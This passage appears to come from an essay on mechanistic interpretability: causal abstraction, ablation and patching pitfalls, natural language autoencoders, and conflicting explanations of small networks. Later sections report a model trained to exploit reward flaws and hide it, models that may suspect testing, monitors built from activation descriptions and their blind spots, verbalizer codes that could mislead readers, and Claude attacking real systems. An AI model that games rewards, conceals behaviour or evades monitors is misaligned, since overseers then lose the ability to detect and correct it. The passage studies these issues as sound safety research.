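*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems* (2026) acknowledges that an agreement score does not by itself rule out a translation that someone has made complicated enough to pass. It recommends giving each variable its own part of the system, penalizing translations that ignore real influences, and changing several variables at once, but says these steps would probably only reduce the problem. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) adds that even exact agreement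 does not show where in a network a variable is.

### A fact about the network or a choice by the analyst

Whether the separate network and the spare-copy network add three numbers differently depends on which translations are permitted. In the separate network, one neuron holds x + y and the other holds z. We can describe this network with two new variables. The first is the sum of the two neurons, x + y + z, which equals the output. The second is the first neuron alone, which holds a copy of x + y that is not used to produce the output. Described this way, the separate network is the spare-copy network. So if every linear translation is equally good, adding z to x + y is no different from adding all three numbers at once while keeping a spare copy of x + y.

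The two networks differ again if we count the neurons themselves as the parts. Deleting the first neuron of the separate network ruins its answers, but deleting the second neuron of the spare-copy network changes nothing.

It is also unclear why rotations should be the limit. No rotation makes the mixed network match the algorithm. But multiplying its second neuron's value by √3 and dividing that neuron's output weight by √3 leaves every answer the same and allows a rotation to separate x + y from z. Whether the network passes would then depend on the units in which one neuron's value is expressed.

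The analyst therefore has to choose what counts as a part. Until someone does, "it adds x and y first" is neither true nor false of these networks. Once the parts are chosen, whether the statement is true is a fact about the network. If the neurons are the parts, describing the spare copy differently cannot make it affect the output. This fits Woodward's requirement, because a dependency always holds between particular quantities. "The network computes X by steps A, B and C" is short for a longer claim that also specifies the translation and the range of inputs.

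Some ways of dividing a network into parts are better than others. Many networks apply a non-linear step to each neuron separately, such as replacing negative values with zero. This gives single neurons a role in the calculation that an arbitrary weighted sum of them lacks, which is a reason to treat neurons as parts of these networks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, also require that a representation carry information, that the network use this information in its task, and that the representation be able to be wrong. In the spare-copy network, the second neuron carries information about x + y, but the network doesn't use it.

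The experiments with Pythia provide another reason to limit translations. For the model with 410 million weights, agreement under linear translations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task. The most complex non-linear translation scored nearly 100 percent throughout, including before training. A score that is the same whether or not a model can do the task reveals little about the model. Sutter and colleagues are inclined to favor linear translations here but admit they cannot justify this formally. Linear translations also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, so these translations too may have learned part of the task.

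### When two interpretations are the same

Researchers face a similar choice when they ask whether two networks use the same algorithm. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) propose that two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. Their test, based on this idea, doesn't require knowing the algorithm.

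The test first makes variants of each network by changing only components that don't affect how it performs the task. It then checks whether each variant's activations are more similar to those of the network it was made from or to those of the other network. If the two networks share an algorithm, both outcomes should be about equally common, and the score is close to 1. If the variants are always more similar to the network they were made from, the score is 0.

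Sun and Toneva tried this on networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six algorithms for the task and made 100 networks for each, all at least 96 percent accurate. Four algorithms sort the list and then check it, and two count to find duplicates. Networks with the same algorithm had high scores. The average score was 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms.

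They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for this task. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. However, two pairs of models from different families scored higher than expected, and it is still unclear why.

This definition of equivalence also needs a limit on translations. If every suitable network implements every algorithm for its task, then all those algorithms have the same implementations, and sorting is equivalent to counting. Sun and Toneva's test avoids this by comparing activations only through linear translations. They also define equivalence relative to a chosen level of abstraction, because they found that leaving the level out has absurd consequences. Sorting upward and sorting downward might count as the same algorithm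 at one level and as different algorithms at a more detailed one.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi could use this to defend a weaker claim about ur-explanations, that all correct explanations of a network are equivalent at a given level of abstraction and under a given class of translations. They would still have to show this, since a network could contain two different structures that both fit.

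## From measurements inside a network to claims about its mechanism

Once a researcher has chosen what counts as a part of a network, "this attention head copies names" is either true or false, but nobody can tell which by looking at the weights. The activations for the sentence about Mary and John show exactly what state the network was in. The claim also covers what the network would have done if the head's output had been different, and what the head does with sentences nobody has tried.

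Researchers can test such claims by changing activations and running the network again, which is much easier than experimenting on a brain. But they cannot test every combination of changes. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, so even for a single sentence there are 2¹⁴⁴ (about 2 × 10⁴³) sets of heads to switch off. An experiment may also put the network into a state that never occurs when it runs normally. The inquiry is therefore still indirect, even though researchers can read every weight and activation.

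*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides this inference into steps, based partly on how neuroscientists have dealt with the same problems. Researchers choose what to measure, then ask whether certain information is present in the network, whether the network uses it, what role each part plays, how the roles are organized, and what stays the same from one network to another. A result at one step does not answer the later questions, and it can lead researchers to return to an earlier step.

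### Choosing the parts

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, as Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) explain in *Unboxing the Black Box*. Instead of treating single neurons as the parts of a network, researchers therefore often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that rewrites the activations of one layer as a sum of *features*, which are fixed patterns of activation across the layer. The autoencoder has many features available, but training penalizes it for using more than a few at a time and for failing to rebuild the original activations. A person or a language model then looks at the texts on which a feature is most active and labels the feature, for example as "Texas".

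If the rebuilt activations are accurate, the researchers know that a few features at a time are enough to describe the activations, but not that the network itself works with those features. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the same activations can be divided into features in more than one way. Autoencoders trained from different random starting values can find different sets of features, although each set as a whole covers much the same directions.

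The labels can also be wrong. Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, point out that researchers test a label by how well it predicts when the feature will be active. If nearly all the texts about Texas in the sample are also about oil, "Texas" and "oil" will predict the feature's activity about equally well, and the wrong label may fail only on a different set of texts.

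### Information that is present but unused

To test whether a layer records the grammatical number of a sentence's subject, researchers can collect the layer's activations for thousands of sentences and train a simple classifier, called a *probe*, to predict from them whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the activations contain that information in a form the probe can extract. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of this kind flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalog of what activations contain.

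But researchers build the probe themselves, and the network's later layers may never extract the information it finds. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which models encoded linguistic properties that their training task did not require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much a property mattered. Neuroscientists can likewise decode what kind of object someone is looking at from activity across much of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how the person will categorize the object.

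The simplest case is the network with an unused spare copy of x + y, which a probe could read perfectly.

### Removing a part

Researchers can test whether a network uses a part by *ablating* it, which means replacing its activations with zeros or with their average over many inputs. If the answers get worse, the network depended on the part for those inputs. If they stay the same, it doesn't follow that the part does nothing.

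That conclusion can be wrong because later parts sometimes compensate for the missing one. Hu and colleagues report that the amount of "self-repair" varies from input to input. In GPT-2 small, Wang and colleagues found heads that contribute little in normal runs but start copying the name when someone disables the heads that usually copy it. Suppose the usual heads add 3 points to the score for "Mary", and the backup heads add 2 points once the usual ones are gone. Ablation then lowers the score by only 1 point, even though the usual heads contribute 3.

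Ablation can also make a part look more important than it is. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region in a zebra finch disrupts the bird's singing at once. Permanently destroying the region also impairs the song, but the song later recovers. Hu and colleagues explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits downstream. Similarly, setting an attention head's output to zero may give later layers a value they never received in training, and the resulting errors may have little to do with what the head normally does.

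### Finding out what a part does

Even an accurate ablation does not show what role a part plays. Disabling either the heads that detect the repeated "John" or the heads that copy "Mary" would lower the score for "Mary". Hu and colleagues therefore recommend stating what operation a part supposedly performs, and predicting which later quantities should change when someone alters the part and which should not.

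*Activation patching*, which replaces a part's activations in one run with those from another, as in the test for causal abstraction, can test such predictions. Šekrst and Geld describe a related experiment in which researchers asked the language model Claude Haiku 3.5 for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A feature labeled "Texas" became active before the model output "Austin". When the researchers suppressed this feature and put in one for California, the output was "Sacramento". This is good evidence for the label because the hypothesis predicted that particular answer rather than just some change in the output.

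Patching results can depend on how researchers alter the input and how they measure the effect. Suppose the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John" is 2 for the original sentence and −6 for an altered one. Patching one head's original activations into the altered run raises the difference to −4, which restores 2 of the 8 lost points, or 25 percent. A difference of d makes "Mary" eᵈ times as probable as "John", so if we count only these two names, patching raises the probability of "Mary" from 0.2 percent to 1.8 percent, compared with 88 percent for the original sentence. By that measure, patching restores less than 2 percent of the loss. Both figures are correct, so whether the head matters depends on whether we are explaining the difference in scores or the probability.

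Patching can also work through a pathway that the network does not normally use. Consider a network whose input is either 1 or −1 and whose output should equal the input. It has three neurons:

- The first holds a copy of the input, but nothing later reads it.
- The second is 0 for every input, but later layers would respond if it changed.
- The third holds the input.

The network's output is the third neuron plus twice the second. Suppose a researcher believes that the sum of the first two neurons carries the input to the output. She runs the network on −1, where this sum is −1, and changes the sum to 1, its value for the input 1. She keeps the first neuron minus the second at −1. The first neuron is now 0 and the second is 1. The third is still −1, so the output is −1 + 2 × 1 = 1, as she predicted. The output matches her prediction for every pair of inputs.

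But the sum has no effect on the output in normal runs. Her change had an effect only because it moved the second neuron away from 0. She could discover this by copying the full values of both neurons from the other run, which leaves the second neuron at 0 and the output at −1. She could also set both neurons to 0 and find that every answer is still right. The variable for carrying a one in Llama 3.1 8B's addition fits this pattern, since swapping it changed the answers but removing it hardly affected the model's accuracy.

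Woodward requires an explanation to be right about how the output would change if the quantities it cites changed, and also about the values of those quantities. The output would change if the second neuron changed, but that neuron is 0 in every normal run, so it cannot explain why the network gives 1 for one input and −1 for another.

### Putting the roles together

To find a circuit, researchers can start with the whole network and cut its connections one after another, usually by patching in activations from an altered input. They keep the connections whose loss makes the output noticeably worse. If the remaining parts perform the task almost as well as the whole network, they are enough to produce the behavior on the tested inputs when everything else is held at the replacement values. But this result does not show how the parts depend on one another.

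Hu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment on mice. Before a mouse makes a planned movement, a region in each half of its brain shows activity that predicts the movement. Each half might maintain the plan separately, or the two might depend on each other. When researchers briefly silenced the region in one half, they disturbed this activity, but it soon recovered. When they silenced it in both halves, the activity had not recovered by the end of the waiting period. The researchers needed both results to infer that either half can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other.

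Similar experiments on a network would disable several parts at once. GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads and 487,344 sets of three, so testing every combination soon takes a lot of computation, even in a small model.

For larger models, researchers often build a *replacement model*, trained to imitate the original but designed so that its features are easier to trace. The circuit they find is a circuit in the replacement, and may not be one in the original. Šekrst and Geld object that researchers judge the replacement by whether its outputs match the original's, and two different mechanisms can produce the same outputs. In the Dallas experiment, the features came from a replacement model, but the answer "Sacramento" came from Claude itself. This weakens the objection, but it doesn't show that Claude has a part corresponding exactly to the "Texas" feature.

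### What stays the same

Researchers can find the best level of description by checking what stays the same across networks. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that the algorithms in some circuits stayed fairly consistent over training and across models of different sizes, even when different components implemented them. A claim about the algorithm may therefore be true of several models when a claim about particular attention heads is true of only one.

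Networks that perform the same task don't always use the same mechanism. GPT-2 and Pythia models, for example, use different circuits to find "Mary". Agreement between networks can also mislead, because researchers who apply the same flawed method to ten networks may wrongly identify the same mechanism in all of them.

### Turning activations into words

All this takes a lot of work for each behavior. A newer approach is to train a language model to describe another model's activations in ordinary English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, do this with two modified copies of the model under study:

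1. The researchers record the model's activations at one layer, for one position in the text.
2. The first copy, the *verbalizer*, receives these activations in place of a word and writes a few short passages about them.
3. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only those passages and tries to reproduce the activations.
4. Training rewards the verbalizer for passages that lead to a closer match, and it improves the reconstructor at the same time.

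When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues started with unmodified copies, the verbalizer wrote nonsense. So they asked another model, Claude Opus 4.5, to imagine what a language model reading the preceding text would be thinking about, and first trained the verbalizer on the resulting summaries of the text. During the main training, a penalty kept the verbalizer close to the style of those summaries.

They measure success by comparing the reconstruction with a guess that is always the average activation:

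score = 1 − (error of the reconstruction / error of the average)

The score is 0 if the text is no more help than the average and 1 if the reconstruction is perfect. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the training on summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end. Anthropic, which developed the method, says it cannot directly check whether a description is accurate because nobody knows what an activation encodes, so it counts a description as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction.

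Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify something without being true of it. Suppose the text reads, "This state is active on words like 'sorry', and it is the model deciding to soften bad news." The reconstructor may need only the first half, in which case the second half could be false without lowering the score.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves more generally that no reconstruction score, however high, can guarantee that readers will learn the truth. If the verbalizer swapped "reward" and "penalty" everywhere and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be as good as before, but a human reader would get the opposite message. Denamganaï also cites an autoencoder whose training began with implausible claims. It reached nearly the same score as the standard one, although judges found about a tenth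 as many of its claims plausible.

Verbalizers do not seem to rely heavily on private codes of this kind. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions or translated them into French, the scores fell only a little. Denamganaï found signs of a private code in one of two autoencoders, but it did not account for the main errors, so a description can be wrong even when it is in plain English.

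Many details in the verbalizer's descriptions are wrong. For a text about Korean historical records, it named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at several positions in the text. On average, deleting true claims hurt the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as the reconstruction improved. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Chen (2026) found with other models that standard training increased unsupported details even as the descriptions became more useful for predicting behavior.

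### Reading the activations or guessing

Those errors concern the input, which anyone can check. People want descriptions mainly to learn what the input does not show, but such a description may be only a good guess by the describing model.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested two earlier methods, LIT and Patchscopes, which use one language model to answer questions about another's activations. The questions were typically about facts such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a comparison, they gave Llama 3.1 8B only the original text and the question. It answered 64 percent correctly, the same as LIT and more than the 38 percent for Patchscopes. Doing well on these questions therefore does not show that a method extracts any information from the activations beyond what the text contains.

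They then trained a model on biographies of invented people. When the names fitted the countries, LIT identified the country 72 percent of the time. When they shuffled the biographies so that the names no longer fitted, LIT's accuracy fell to 3 percent. It was 0 percent when the names and countries were also fictional.

In a further test, Li and colleagues taught the fictional facts to the describing model. LIT's average accuracy over six kinds of facts was about 24 percent when the model under study had also learned the facts and 27 percent when it had not. The figures for Patchscopes were 35 and 37 percent. The descriptions apparently reflected what the describing models themselves had learned.

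These results do not automatically apply to natural language autoencoders, which work differently and receive no question that could suggest an answer. Denamganaï tested autoencoders for two models by having a language model judge read the description of an activation and rank several short accounts of the conversation it came from. One account was true, and the others changed one or two details. On a scale where 0 is the result with mismatched descriptions and 100 is a perfect ranking, the judge scored 12 for one model and about 25 for the other. With the conversation itself, it scored 92 to 100. Monitors did much better when they only had to pick out the right conversation, scoring 58 to 74 for the first model.

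Denamganaï also tested for information that the conversation does not reveal, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused a model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Running the models again without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint.

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from cases that researchers confirmed by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions mentioned Russian well before the model replied, and before anything in the message plausibly suggested it. This led Fraser-Taliente and colleagues to suspect, and then find, training examples with translated questions and untranslated answers.

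They also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes in the activations. When the model was about to finish a rhyme with "rabbit", changing the description to "mouse" altered the rhyme about half the time. In another test, the model's instructions implied that it would earn a reward for even numbers, but the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model much more likely to give an odd number. The edited text did not mention odd numbers, so the edit did more than push the model toward a word in the description. Šekrst and Geld reply that this shows the state affects the choice, but not that the state is a belief about rewards. It could also represent the instructions or a tendency toward a particular output.

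The same question arises when a model may suspect that it is being tested without saying so. Nobody can observe this suspicion directly, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked whether descriptions mentioned testing more often when suspicion should be higher. The descriptions mentioned testing more often for tests than for ordinary use, and generally less often when researchers made the tests more realistic. Mentions also rose when researchers pushed the activations toward a pattern associated with being tested, and fell when they pushed them away from it. Šekrst and Geld object that a state recording only that a prompt looks artificial would give the same results. The evidence supports the claim that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use better than it supports the claim that they track suspicion.

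In another study, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave automated auditors a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in its reward system and hide this. Auditors with an autoencoder could discover the cause of this behavior without seeing any training data. But the verbalizer was a copy of the altered model, so it may have contributed knowledge from its own weights, as Li and colleagues found with older methods. That would matter to someone claiming that a particular activation contained the information, though not much to an auditor who only wants to know what the model learned.

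Several groups are trying to reduce these errors. Chen rewards descriptions for narrowing down the range of possible activations, which limits the growth in unsupported details. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) let the verbalizer use several layers and positions at once and obtained fewer false claims, though they found that long training can worsen some auditing results. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) reconstruct the source text from the activation, then have a separate model answer questions about the reconstruction. This shows what each answer is based on, but the reconstruction describes the input, which a monitor can usually read anyway.

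### What a monitor needs to get right

Anthropic's interpretability team spent years trying to explain neural networks completely, by dividing them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. In December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now concentrates on work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write may catch fewer problems. Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, which Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) describe in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

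Tools that turn activations into text are now the basis of monitors that Anthropic runs on deployed models. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Anthropic can still use them because a monitor's alarm does not have to be an explanation.

Suppose that 100 of a million conversations involve serious misconduct, and that a monitor flags 90 percent of these and 4 percent of the rest. It flags about 40,000 conversations, of which only 90, or roughly 1 in 450, involve misconduct. Even so, investigators have 40,000 conversations to check instead of a million. The text behind an alarm needs to meet only the consistency condition, since it is offered as a possibility that is worth checking and that nobody has ruled out. Because the monitor misses 10 cases, it should not be the only defense, and the absence of an alarm does not clear a model, although Šekrst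 and Geld fear that regulators will assume it does.

This use still depends on a true claim about the monitor, namely that in the conversations where people rely on it, alarms are more common when there is misconduct. Researchers can measure this for models they have trained to misbehave, but a model with a goal that nobody planted may differ. If the descriptions actually depend on how artificial a prompt looks, a monitor meant to detect when a model suspects it is being tested will work on crude tests and fail on realistic ones. So even people who care only about alarms have a reason to find out what the descriptions depend on.

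Lindsey's team also investigates why models have misbehaved, including cases in which Claude attacked real computer systems, and explains the causes to the public. These explanations require more than a plausible description. If investigators say that a model broke into a system because it believed it was in a simulation, the break-in must have depended on that belief, or on an internal state that the word "belief" fairly describes. This is Woodward's version of the truth condition. To meet the support condition, investigators also need evidence before they assert the explanation, such as an experiment in which changing the state changes the behavior and the rival accounts predict something else. Investigators can use the description to choose which state to change, but a high reconstruction score cannot replace the experiment.

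## When incompatible explanations pass the same tests

An experiment can rule out a rival account of a network only if that account predicts a different result. Researchers usually test the one account they have in mind, so they seldom learn how many others would have passed the same test. In very small networks, they can find out by testing every candidate.

### Every explanation of a tiny network

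Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained small networks on tasks such as "exclusive or", where the output should be 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. Several algorithms can do this. One checks that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another checks whether only the left input is 1 and whether only the right one is, then outputs 1 if either check succeeds.

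Researchers commonly look for an explanation in one of two ways. They find a circuit that does the task by itself and then interpret its neurons, or they choose an algorithm and look for neurons that match its steps. Méloux and colleagues tried both on a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each. They ran every possible circuit without the rest of the network, and 85 gave all the right answers. Each had an average of 536 interpretations that fitted the activations of its neurons, or about 45,500 in total. They then took two algorithms and found 159 ways of matching them to the network that passed every replacement test, including some for each algorithm.

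They count two explanations as incompatible if both answer the same question with the same kind of simplification but describe different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. An even smaller network shows how this can happen. Its inputs, x and y, are each 0 or 1. Neuron A holds x + y. Neuron B holds x + y − 0.5, or 0 if that is negative. The output is 3A − 4B, and anything above 0.5 counts as a 1.

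| Inputs equal to 1 | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| One | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |

We could take A to mean "at least one input is 1", counting any value above 0 as a yes, and B to mean "both inputs are 1", counting only its highest value as a yes. We could equally well swap these readings, so that A means "both" and B means "at least one". Either way, the labels fit every activation and lead to the right answers.

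The replacement test can distinguish these two readings. If we give the network the inputs 0 and 0 but set A to the value it has when one input is 1, the output becomes 3, which counts as a 1. This is expected if A means "at least one". If A means "both", the output should have stayed at 0, since "both" is false whether one input is 1 or neither is. The second reading is therefore wrong about how the output depends on A, although it fits every normal run.

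In the networks that Méloux and colleagues trained, many accounts passed even the replacement test, and the number grew quickly with network size. As the size of each hidden layer increased from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches to an algorithm from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the researchers found none. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one match, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

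All 45,500 interpretations of the first network are explanations under the consistency condition, but under the support condition an interpretation is an explanation only if something besides fit favors it. Evidence that fits 536 incompatible interpretations equally well cannot by itself make any of them more than about 0.2 percent probable.

It is unclear how far this applies to larger models. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so few tests can expose a wrong explanation. Networks that learned several tasks at once also had fewer explanations, at least up to four tasks. But Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that worked. They think anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large models should have to show why.

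### Thousands of analyses of one task

Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, but researchers can repeat a search for circuits in many reasonable ways. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, did this for GPT-2 small and the sentences about Mary and John. Mahale wanted to find out whether companies could use circuits in the technical documentation that the European Union's AI Act requires for high-risk systems. Such documentation would not be very useful if two competent analysts would file contradictory accounts of the same system.

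Anyone who searches for a circuit has to choose how to score connections, what to substitute for the connections they remove, how to measure success, and how much success is enough. Mahale took each option from published software, registered the plan in advance, and ran 15,840 combinations. Of these, 8,279 produced no circuit that met the chosen standard. The other 7,561 each produced a circuit, which a fixed program turned into a claim about where in the network the circuit mainly lies and how many components it involves.

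Two of these claims chosen at random disagree 73.2 percent of the time. The most common claim, from 41.1 percent of the analyses, was that the behavior comes from many components, mainly in the early layers. The next most common, at 28.5 percent, was that it comes from a few components, mainly in the late layers.

| Analyses compared | Pairs that disagree |
|---|---|
| All | 73.2% |
| Same measure of success | 59.4% |
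| Same circuit size | 27.5% |
| Same circuit size, comparing location only | 27.1% |
| Random circuits, same size | 42.3% |

Much of the disagreement comes from differences in the size of the circuits, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 of the network's 32,491 connections. At each of the two largest sizes, every analysis led to the same claim. But even among circuits of the same size, more than a quarter of the pairs differed on location. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 percent of their combined connections.

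The comparison with random circuits gives some support to the search methods. At every size up to 200 connections, the circuits they found agreed more often than random ones, so the searches were picking up something about the network. Between 500 and 2,000 connections, random circuits agreed more often, because a random circuit that large touches nearly every component and so nearly always leads to the same claim.

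The 73.2 percent figure probably overstates how much careful analysts would disagree. A third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 connections, and circuits of that size gave the right answer only about half the time. Few people would offer such a circuit as an explanation of a model that nearly always prefers the right name to the wrong one. More than half of the claims also came from one of the four measures of success, because most circuits failed the other three. The study covers only one model and one task, though Mahale has registered a plan to repeat it on a Pythia model.

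### Two explanations of the same kind of network

In the best-studied conflict, two teams published different explanations of how networks combine rearrangements. There are 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Doing one rearrangement and then another always has the same result as a single one of the 120, and the network has to compute which one. Mathematicians call a system like this a *group*.

Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, concluded that the networks use matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each rearrangement can have its own matrix, chosen so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined rearrangement. A set of matrices with this property is a *representation* of the group. According to Chughtai and colleagues, the network does the following:

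1. It looks up the matrices for the two inputs.
2. It multiplies them.
3. For each of the 120 possible answers, it multiplies the result by the matrix that would undo that answer, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal.

In one of the representations these networks learn, the sum in the last step is one less than the number of objects that return to their original places. The sum reaches its maximum of 4 only for the right answer, because only undoing the right answer puts all five objects back.

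Chughtai and colleagues found that two representations accounted for 85 percent of the variation in one network's outputs. The network failed when they removed the parts that were important on their account, but it did as well as before or better when they removed the rest.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, studied the same kind of network and reached a different conclusion. They found that nearly every neuron sorts rearrangements into sets called *cosets*, for example by where they move a particular object. One neuron might check whether the combined rearrangement moves the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose the first rearrangement moves that object to place m, and the second moves the object in place k to place 1. The object that started in place 5 ends up in place 1 exactly when k and m are the same. To check this, the neuron subtracts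 the number it uses for m from the number it uses for k (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4), which gives 0 only when k and m match. The network needs 25 such checks, one for each pair of starting and ending places, to identify the combined rearrangement.

To test this, Stander and colleagues altered 128 trained networks. Reversing the sign of one input's contribution reduced accuracy to 0 percent, but reversing both left it at 100 percent, as their account predicts. They also made the neurons drop the minus sign from negative totals instead of outputting 0. The networks became more confident in the right answers, which Stander and colleagues said the matrix account did not predict. Except in one very simple representation, they found no sign that the networks looked up matrices or multiplied them. They argued that a network that counts shared cosets would produce much the same outputs as one that multiplies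 matrices.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, then trained 100 more networks. They found that each neuron's values came from a single representation and were also nearly constant on cosets, so both teams had correctly described the individual neurons. But neither team had explained how the neurons work together.

Wu and colleagues found that the matrices rearrange a small set of points. With four objects, these can be the corners of a tetrahedron, and with five, they can be five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. Each neuron corresponds to a pair of points, so a complete circuit for five points covers all 25 pairs. This also explained why networks learn one representation much more often than another whose matrices are the same size. The common one needs 5 points and therefore 25 neurons, while the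 rare one needs 10 points and 100 neurons.

To compare the accounts, Wu and colleagues tried to turn each one into a proof that a network is accurate. They built an idealized network that follows the account exactly and calculated how far its score for the right answer exceeds its other scores. Then they calculated the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealized ones. If the margin is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

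Using their own account, they could guarantee an accuracy of at least 95 percent for 45 of the 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to check every input. The coset account gave a guarantee of 0 percent for every network. They could not get a useful guarantee from the matrix account either, because it did not explain how the neurons carry out the multiplication.

Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a guarantee of 0 percent doesn't refute the coset account, since their calculations may have been too cautious. But they also found a problem with the evidence for it when they repeated the alterations on networks that add numbers and keep only the remainder after dividing by 53. Because 53 is prime, these networks have no cosets they could use. Yet reversing one sign again reduced accuracy to 0 percent, reversing both left it at 99.7 percent, and changing how the neurons treat negative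 totals again helped. The alterations could have refuted the coset account, but passing was only weak evidence for it, since networks without cosets pass too.

The new account was more convincing because it implied the patterns both teams had found and supported guarantees that the earlier accounts could not. But this applies to only about half of the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected the others and found that 45 of the 100 did not fit their account.

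*Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines mathematically whether training leads these networks to discover representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that which representations a network learns depends on the random numbers at the start of training. It adds that two networks that fit their training data equally well can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs if they learned different algorithms.

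### Finding structure in untrained networks

Wu and colleagues tested the evidence for the coset account on networks that could not use cosets. A more general check is to apply a method to an untrained network, as Sutter and colleagues did with their translations. If the method finds a procedure there, the result is a false positive.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) collects cases of this kind. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found brain regions that seemed to respond. They had tested so many small regions that some appeared to respond by chance, and the standard analysis did not correct for this.

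Several interpretability methods have produced similar results. Heat maps that mark the important parts of an image can look plausible even after someone randomizes the network's weights. Sparse autoencoders find features that seem meaningful in untrained language models. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports an example with 300 sentences from film reviews, in which a simple probe of an untrained language model predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. Even random weights turn different words into different activations, so the probe may simply be detecting words such as "wonderful".

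*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes treating an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would first specify which questions about the network the explanation should answer, what kinds of explanation they will consider, and how they will measure errors. Each candidate explanation e then has an average error:

L(e) = average, over all the questions, of the difference between e's answer and the network's answer

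The questions can be about experiments, such as what the network would output if someone changed an activation. The best explanation is the one with the lowest average error. If several incompatible explanations tie, researchers should report all of them. Because they can ask only a limited number of questions, they should also report how uncertain their estimate of the average error is.

They should also compare the result with a baseline, such as the same analysis of networks with random weights. Suppose a probe is right 80 percent of the time on a trained network and 72 percent on untrained ones, where guessing would give 50 percent. Training then accounts for only 8 of the 30 points above guessing. If the trained network scores higher than all of 20 untrained ones, the probability of this by chance is 1 in 21, or just under 5 percent. Milder baselines randomize only one part of the network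 or use a partly trained version.

Comparison with a baseline can identify explanations that come from the method rather than from anything the network learned, but it isn't enough to choose between two explanations that both beat the baseline. The matrix and coset accounts, for example, both described patterns that appeared during training.

### Why explanations disagree

When two explanations pass the same tests, one of them may be false. In the two-neuron network above, an experiment can show that A does not mean "both inputs are 1".

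The network might also carry out the task in more than one way at once, and each mechanism might be enough on its own. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja et al., 2025) describes an example from earlier research on networks that add numbers the way a clock adds hours, so that 8 + 7 is 3. These networks represent both numbers as points on a circle. Some circuits, called "clocks", add the angles of the two points, while others, called "pizzas", take the midpoint between them. Both kinds can occur in the same network.

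If a network has two mechanisms that are each sufficient for a task, it is false that either is the only one. Researchers can test for this by disabling the mechanisms separately and then together, as neuroscientists did with the two halves of the mouse brain. Each of the 85 circuits that Méloux and colleagues found can do the task by itself, so they are not all rivals in this sense. But that doesn't show that the network relies on all 85 when it runs normally.

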